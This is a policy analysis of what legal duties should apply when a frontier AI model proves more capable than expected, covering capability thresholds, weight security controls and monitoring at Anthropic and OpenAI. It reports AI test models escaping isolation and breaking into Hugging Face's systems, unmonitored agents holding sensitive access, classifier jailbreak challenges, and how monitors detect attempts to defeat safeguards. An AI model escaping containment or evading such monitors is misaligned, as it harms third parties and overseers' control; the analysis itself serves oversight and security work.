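# Legal duties when an AI model proves more capable than expected

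## How a trained model can prove more capable than expected

Developers train a large AI model on data rather than programming its abilities one by one, then test it to find out what it can do. The results sometimes surprise them. Most of the surprises are harmless or welcome, but a few are dangerous. A model may turn out to be able to break into well-defended computer systems, or to guide someone with a little scientific training through making a weapon. By then the developer has usually saved several copies of the model, and staff or customers may already be using it. The duties that the law can usefully impose on the developer from that point depend on how models are made and when anyone can know what they can do.

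### Making and testing a large model

A large model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and anyone who has the model's weights can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model through methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training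 and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular points. After training, they connect the model to filters that block harmful requests, tools such as a web browser, and "scaffolding", the code that lets a model plan and work through long tasks. Staff often use the model internally before outsiders get access.

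Developers look for dangerous abilities at several of these points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's procedure. The company works out how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, builds a set of tasks as proxies for the abilities this would take, and sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the misuse becomes possible. Each threshold corresponds to a score on the tasks, and only models that reach that score need special protection against that misuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine of them, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

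Safeguards take time to build, so Google DeepMind plans to prepare them according to when it expects a model to reach each capability threshold. Shah and colleagues state that this plan assumes general ability will not make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If a model reaches a threshold earlier than forecast, the safeguards may not be ready.

### Three sources of surprise

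*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes the "unexpected capabilities problem": dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after release. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. The paper cites arithmetic puzzles, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, though it acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these sudden jumps are. It is also impossible to test a general model for every task it might be good at. As the paper points out, a developer may learn how important it was to keep a model from spreading only after publishing it or having it stolen.

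A model's abilities sometimes grow faster during training than the developer's past experience would predict. Anthropic described such a case in the April 2026 system card, or published test report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very strong, and the company held a 24-hour safety review, its first of that kind, before letting staff use the model widely on February 24. Testing then showed what the company called "a striking leap" in cyber ability. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill came with general improvement in coding, reasoning and working independently, without training specifically for it.

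To measure the jump, Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one index of ability and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company divided the record. The range is wide partly because too few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found a step up over earlier models, in a field where the best systems of two years before could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records doubters' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That comparison is more relevant to how far the model was ahead of its rivals than to whether Anthropic saw the jump coming.

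A surprise can also come from how a model was tested. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do with good prompts, tools, more computing time or further training, and a test with weak elicitation gives a capable model a low score. A test given too early also understates what the model will be able to do, because training continues after the tested checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint about a month after the model's launch. The checkpoint completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's earlier result was presumably correct for the earlier checkpoint, but it was out of date within weeks.

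Ordinary testing mistakes can also make a model seem less capable than it is. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. It reran the tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and corrected the scores, which didn't change any of its earlier conclusions. But the company admitted that oversights it found late in the process had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

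Short tests can also miss problems that emerge in longer use, though the evidence for this is clearer for models' behaviour than for their abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying conduct at Anthropic appeared only after the 24-hour review, once staff were using the model under monitoring. It is hard to reproduce days of networked work in one day of testing, and an ability that takes days to appear would be as easy to miss as bad behaviour.

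Finally, a finished model can become more capable without any change to its weights. The clearest measurement comes from the same Anthropic report. In one of its tests, a model has to make demanding code run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of skilled human work, and a 300-fold speedup as equal to forty. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, well beyond the forty-hour mark. Nothing dangerous followed, and Anthropic no longer relies on this test to show that a model is below a threshold, because recent models all do too well on it. But if a legal duty had depended on the forty-hour mark, the choice of scaffold would have decided whether the duty applied.

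*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways to make a trained model more capable: letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers to one question, and giving it memory and tools. Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and customers can often do it themselves. OpenAI's safety policy, which METR quotes, therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". That seems right, and it creates a difficulty for any rule that requires a developer to test a model once and certify the result.

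### Crossing and discovery

In this report, a crossing occurs when a model reaches a capability threshold, whether or not anyone knows it. Discovery occurs when the developer concludes that a crossing has happened, or can no longer rule it out. Between the crossing and its discovery, the developer treats a dangerous model as an ordinary one.

| Point in time | What happens | What the developer knows |
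|---|---|---|
| Training starts | The developer commits chips, data and money | The planned computing power, and a forecast of ability |
| Crossing | The model reaches a capability threshold | Possibly nothing |
| First suspicion | A test or a report from a user means the developer can no longer rule out a crossing | That the model may be dangerous |
| Determination | Further testing shows that the model has reached the threshold | That the model is dangerous |
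| Safeguards ready | Security and limits on use match the ability | How well the protections held up in tests |
| Release | Outsiders get access | Whatever users go on to find |

The gap runs from when a model crosses the capability threshold to when the safeguards are ready. Before anyone suspects the crossing, a duty to respond is useless because nobody knows there is anything to respond to, so only a duty to test well can shorten this part of the gap. After the first suspicion, the developer knows enough to act, and most of the duties discussed below apply at this stage. The model's weights are exposed to theft throughout the gap. Anderljung and colleagues point out that theft is possible before release, so withholding a model from the public does not close the gap.

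Real cases do not always follow this order. A user may discover an ability months after release, and a new scaffold can raise a model's capabilities past a threshold after training has ended.

Under this definition, discovery occurs at the first suspicion, even if the company has not yet made a determination. Companies already announce both suspicions and determinations. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, announced that Astra had reached that level. A company may also never reach a determination. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological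 weapons, but it applied strong safeguards against this anyway.

The wording of a legal duty determines what happens when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the duty begins only when a model "has reached" the threshold, a developer can delay it by testing slowly or half-heartedly. If it begins when the developer "cannot rule out" a crossing, uncertainty is enough to trigger the duty, and the developer has a reason to find out. The drawback of the second wording is false alarms, which are likely to become common as models improve and the old tests stop separating safe models from dangerous ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests building in a margin of safety. If lawmakers set the threshold somewhat below the level that worries people, the developer has a chance to notice before a model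 reaches that level.

### Computing power as a trigger, and test results as a trigger

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before the run begins, because it has to plan for the chips and the time. A law can therefore attach duties to that figure in advance. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A law that depends on test results usually cannot apply until training has produced a checkpoint worth testing, unless it accepts a forecast instead.

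This is largely why lawmakers start with computing power, which Raman and colleagues describe as the common first measure for picking out models that need closer attention. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues similarly argued that rules should cover models that could have dangerous abilities, since nobody could reliably predict which ones would be dangerous. They suggested a very large amount of training compute as one way to find these models.

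Training compute is only a proxy for capability, however, and it is becoming a less accurate one. Ansari compares the EU's threshold with the 10<sup>26</sup> figure in a since-revoked American executive order and finds that neither counts the computing power spent while a model is in use. In his example, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model compensates by reasoning for longer or trying many times. A developer can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one. Training compute can therefore reasonably guide decisions about whom to watch, but it is a poor basis for deciding what a particular model requires.

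OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, follows the legal compute thresholds, but the company's voluntary policy does not.

### Duties at discovery, and who imposes them

Once a developer has made the discovery, law can attach six kinds of duty:

- Secure the weights, by strengthening protection against theft for the model and for every stored checkpoint.
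- Hold the model, by delaying or suspending its release or use until it meets set conditions.
- Limit access to a chosen group while wider release waits.
- Notify a public authority, within a fixed time, of what the tests showed.
- Trace copies and descendants, including fine-tuned versions and models that someone trained on the first model's outputs, a technique known as distillation.
- Pay for harm, which may include harm the model did before anyone understood its abilities.

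Companies have promised several of these things without a law requiring them to. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A statute applies whether or not a company agrees, and a regulator or court can enforce it, whereas a company writes its own policy, judges whether it has followed it, and can change it. Under OpenAI's policy, the company's leadership makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework and rewrote it in February 2026, two months before announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its decision to keep that model from general release did not stem from the policy. Companies can also refuse a government's request unless a law or an order backs it.

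California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer can therefore break the law by violating its own framework, though it still writes much of that framework itself.

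## Claude Opus 4 and raising the security of weights already in storage

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of safeguards in the company's policy, without having determined that the model needed them. All of its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the two standards involved, a deployment standard that makes a model harder to misuse and a security standard that makes its weights harder to steal.

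This was an easier case because Anthropic had expected its next model to come near a capability threshold and had started work on the safeguards early. But the weights still existed before the company declared that it had met the new standard.

### Acting on uncertainty

A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it. But that model had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons, and after its launch Anthropic decided to give its next frontier model ASL-3 protection whether or not this proved necessary. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice with them.

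Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, including some about acquiring a virus. It was better at using tools and at multi-step work. It also behaved more worryingly in red-teaming sessions, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

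This evidence shows that Claude Opus 4 was better than its predecessor at tasks that matter for building weapons, but it doesn't show that a novice could have built one with the model's help. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), however, the company had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them.

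Further testing has not made these questions easier. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing was not strong evidence of high risk either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A law that applied only after proof that a model had crossed the threshold might never have applied to Claude Opus 4.

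### Why filters on use depend on secure weights

The deployment standard relies mainly on classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past an earlier version of the classifiers, built to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions, four succeeded on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. When someone finds a way around the classifiers, Anthropic can often adjust them within ten days.

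Classifiers only work while users reach the model through systems that run them. Someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without them. Fine-tuning can probably also remove the model's trained refusals, as Anthropic acknowledged in its policy. A developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can repair a weak filter after release.

### Attackers inside and outside the standard

ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights by hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-backed programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover state-backed programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-scale resources. Anthropic reasoned that the model should add little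 to the harm these attackers could already do.

The treatment of employees is more contentious. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, days before the launch, removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard must cover. These people have the shortest route to the weights, because they have standing access to the systems that process them or can request temporary access. Before this change, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state.

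Anthropic explained this in a changelog retained in its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. It thought employees added little to this risk because few of them could steal the weights. That reasoning seems reasonable if a thief keeps the weights or sells them once, but it is much weaker if the thief publishes them, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy.

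### Four of the controls

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. It described four of them in some detail.

Two-party control governs access to the weights. An employee who needs them must identify themselves with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account cannot reach the weights without also fooling a second person.

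Software allowlisting protects employees' computers. The company keeps a list of approved programs and blocks all others, so it doesn't have to recognise every harmful program. Anthropic claims only that this stops less sophisticated malware, and an attacker can still abuse an approved program.

Change management covers the code around the weights. Programmers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code so that others can verify where each change came from. Some changes need extra reviewers, and named teams are responsible for the most critical parts. These controls are meant to stop an attacker from slipping a back door into the company's tools. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, mostly in less sensitive files.

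The limits on outgoing data are less conventional, and they exploit the size of the weights. Anthropic explained at the launch that if data can leave a secure environment only slowly, a thief needs a long time to remove a whole model, and the security team has longer to notice and block the traffic. As an illustration, take a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and suppose that a thief can send out 10 megabytes a second. The theft takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. At 1 megabyte a second it would take more than three weeks, and at 100 it would take under six hours. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic has not published its real ones.)

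The delay helps only if someone is watching for theft. A thief can shorten it by compressing the weights or using several routes at once, and the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to finish before being detected.

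### What a later upgrade cannot repair

All four controls protect weights only from the day they take effect. Encrypting the originals, as OpenAI later did with Astra's weights, does not stop someone from using an unencrypted copy made earlier.

The developer may also have its own copies that the upgrade misses. Backups can be on older storage with older passwords, and researchers may have left checkpoints on another computing cluster. A checkpoint from late in training can be nearly as capable as the finished model. People who could download the weights under the old rules may also have done so, perhaps for ordinary work, and some may since have left the company.

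As a second invented example, suppose that the chance of an undetected theft is 1% a month under the old security, and that six months pass between the crossing and its discovery. The chance of getting through all six months without a theft is 0.99 to the sixth power, or about 0.94. This leaves about a 6% chance that the weights were stolen before the upgrade. The calculation assumes that the months are independent and equally risky. Real months are not, partly because a company that has just announced a powerful model probably attracts more thieves.

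Six months is a plausible guess for how long a weakness can last unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That gap concerned misuse rather than theft, but a security gap of the same length, with the same 1% monthly risk of theft, would carry about a 10% chance of a theft overall.

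### What a legal duty could add

The EU AI Act already imposes a general duty of security on makers of models with systemic risk. A law could also require a developer that discovers its model is more capable than expected to review how the weights have been stored so far. The developer would naturally start by listing every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, backups and copies that cloud partners hold, and recording who could access each one and since when. Anthropic's ASL-2 rules already restricted weights to approved storage, so a well-run company should have much of this information.

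The developer would then search its logs for signs of an earlier theft, such as odd downloads or large transfers at night. The search can give the developer and the authorities better evidence of whether a theft occurred. In the example above, suppose that the logs would reveal four thefts out of five. If a thorough search finds nothing, the chance that somebody has stolen the weights falls from about 6% to just over 1%. The search loses this benefit if the developer deleted its logs after thirty days, so a duty to keep them has to apply before anyone has discovered anything.

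Replacing credentials keeps out an intruder who got in under the old security and may still hold working passwords or keys. The developer could also delete copies of the weights it does not need, which leaves fewer to steal. But it should keep at least one well-protected copy, since investigators may want to test the model, and it should keep its records of where the deleted copies were.

The law would also need a deadline. In version 2.2 Anthropic promised to act "promptly", without naming a number of days. Isolating the weights should be much faster than rebuilding a company's security, so a statute could set a short limit for isolation and a longer one for the rebuilding. If the limits are too short for an honest company to meet, it has a reason to delay finding out that its model is more capable than expected.

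### RAND's security levels

A duty to upgrade also needs a standard for how much security is enough. RAND, an American research organisation, offered a scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and later policies have borrowed from it.

| Level | Attackers that the security should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
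| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations, in their top-priority operations |

The attackers that ASL-3 covers are closest to those in SL3, except that Anthropic excluded the insiders with the best access. The leading developers are hard to place on this scale in 2026 from what they publish. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's own commitments are weaker. For models that could help develop such weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could speed up AI research, it plans ambitious security research but doesn't guarantee a level of security.

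SL5 appears to be out of reach for any company alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that it was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A law that required SL5 as soon as a developer discovered a model's unexpected capabilities would in practice force the developer to delete the model or hand it to someone with better security.

### What Anthropic promised if safeguards were late

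Version 2.2 also covered what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic would begin with interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up. It might prevent misuse by blocking some answers, sending questions on risky subjects to a weaker model or making its monitoring more sensitive. It might also move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else to prevent theft.

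Anthropic promised that if interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, it would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. It expected to need withdrawal or deletion only rarely, and it used neither with Claude Opus 4 because it judged that it had met both standards at launch.

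A legislature could copy much of this, but its weak point is that the company makes the decisions itself. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would judge whether an interim measure was good enough, then share their plan with the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. No outsider had the power to overrule them or to verify that a model had been deleted.

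### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced these promises on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy no longer includes the promises to withdraw a model or delete its weights if safeguards were late.

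*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds the commitment to pause in every version of the policy from the first, in 2023, through 2.2. Version 3.0 promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, then defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic had such a model and a clear lead, it would hold back until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model could make that argument, Anthropic would hold back until its own precautions were as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

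The later updates changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it began requiring itself to disclose, in general terms, when it had cut material from the public version of a risk report.

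Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could not make a strong public case that a model was dangerous. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. And the higher levels of the old policy required measures that one company might be unable to achieve. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its influence and ability to do safety research.

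Critics had already objected to the way Anthropic revised its promises. The company had once promised to define its tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, two months before it launched its first ASL-3 model, explaining that capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the launch that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its version history. The objection is stronger for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause as models were approaching the levels at which keeping it would be expensive.

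Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it is stronger as an explanation of why voluntary promises fail than as a case against requiring developers to keep them, because a statute would also bind careless competitors. Anthropic itself comes close to this view, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

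Anthropic has since held a model back without a published rule that clearly required it to. On November 30, 2026, it announced a delay of at least six weeks, though accounts differ on what it delayed. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release, and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Johnson, chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes pause without a binding promise, but Anthropic chose the length and will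 judge for itself when its progress is satisfactory.

### Outside review of the risk reports

Version 3.0 replaces fixed safeguards with more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and under some conditions it must let outside experts review the full text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the security of weights in its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The placement makes sense because AI agents now do much of the work inside the company and may have access that only employees once had. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

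*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR, an outside group, had already assessed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) later reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. An updated review anticipated the revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

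The review is relevant to any duty that relies on a company's own monitoring, including searching old logs for signs of theft, although it was not an audit of weight security. Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

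## OpenAI's Astra and a threshold crossed during development

Anthropic decided to give its next model stronger safeguards before it had finished testing Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had much less time with Astra, a model it was still developing in the summer of 2026. After a few days of tests in early August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in its policy. The policy did not yet specify any safeguards for that level.

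OpenAI had partly anticipated this. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking contests) rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The company began planning as though each new model could reach High, the lower of the two danger levels in its policy. It released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it was facing the upper level, Critical.

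### Why Critical models need safeguards before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

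In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse. It must also protect the weights during development and, for cyber models, guard against misaligned behaviour before staff use the model on a large scale. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have the full safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A High model mostly makes existing attacks easier, so keeping it away from outsiders removes much of the danger. With a Critical model, one person could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. An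 employee, a thief or the model itself could therefore cause harm while the company is still testing it.

Events in July had already cast doubt on this dividing line. OpenAI models under test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Astra was not involved. The main model involved was an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If a model of that size can do damage during a test, it is hard to justify requiring strong containment only once a model reaches Critical.

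### From August 7 to September 3

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place.

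On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described changes throughout training. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

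The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with tests led by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was wary of this result because Astra's training data might have included the flaws or discussions of them. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known, which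 OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

In the expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI ran the benchmarks with the access it gives approved security users rather than the stricter settings for ordinary customers, which was sensible because the threshold concerns what the model can do.

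The evidence for the first condition is strong, although the definition refers to "many" systems and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have tested more than it described. It published no separate result for the second condition, but meeting either condition is enough. There is little reason to suspect that the company exaggerated, since the finding delayed a product and made it more expensive to run.

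### What changed, and what prompted it

OpenAI was responding to two events, and its accounts of which event led to which measure are not entirely consistent. On August 18 it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But its post that day gave both the Hugging Face breach and Astra as reasons. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the breach to harden its systems. The table shows which event most likely led to each measure.

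| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopping research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mainly the breach |
| Monitoring of tool use in training and tests, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Both |
| Strictest isolation for Astra and other cyber work | Both |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Astra |
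| Stronger protection and encryption of the weights | Astra |
| Monitoring of all tool use by Astra, including everyday use by staff | Astra |
| Limits on advanced cyber features at launch | Astra |

The isolation rules separate model-written code from the rest of the network. OpenAI designed them so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that an intruder could exploit and reduced the number of standing permissions. The encryption covered checkpoints as well as the finished model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and a model had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.

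The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough and expensive automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent page. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, which applies the "cannot rule out" standard to a single job rather than a whole model.

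OpenAI estimated that monitoring required extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. A model running on 100 chips would need about 20 more for monitoring, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes this extra compute to the wider coverage of tool use. A company that skips monitoring can use those chips for training instead, which is a good reason to impose the duty on every large developer or none.

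At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber features and planned to extend access to approved defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the restriction would also block some legitimate work. Businesses and agencies would have to wait for help finding weaknesses in their own systems.

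The measures prompted by Astra alone mostly protected or monitored that one model. The step closest to a legal order to stop training was mainly a response to an actual break-in. For lawmakers, the case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a company will stop training in response to a test result alone.

### The promise to halt

The *Preparedness Framework* contained a more drastic commitment to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical, until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The framework includes a long appendix of controls for High models but nothing comparable for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but the update was not ready when Astra reached that level.

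OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, slowed the rest and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, rather than halting all development. Whether this broke the promise depends on when the model "reached" Critical. Fortune reported on August 18 that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was a Critical risk, while OpenAI's post said only that it "may" be. If the promise took effect on August 7, OpenAI fell short of it. If it took effect with the formal finding on September 1, OpenAI could answer that its safeguards were ready by then, so no halt was needed.

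The second reading seems closer to the text. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not clearly require the halt on the basis of a forecast or a suspicion. A legislature copying this promise would need to require the halt on suspicion as well.

It would also need to say what counts as specifying a standard. The September 1 post requires OpenAI's safeguards to "robustly" prevent attackers from using Astra for the most serious kinds of attack, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These goals are reasonable, but without a measurable level of protection, others can't easily judge whether OpenAI met them.

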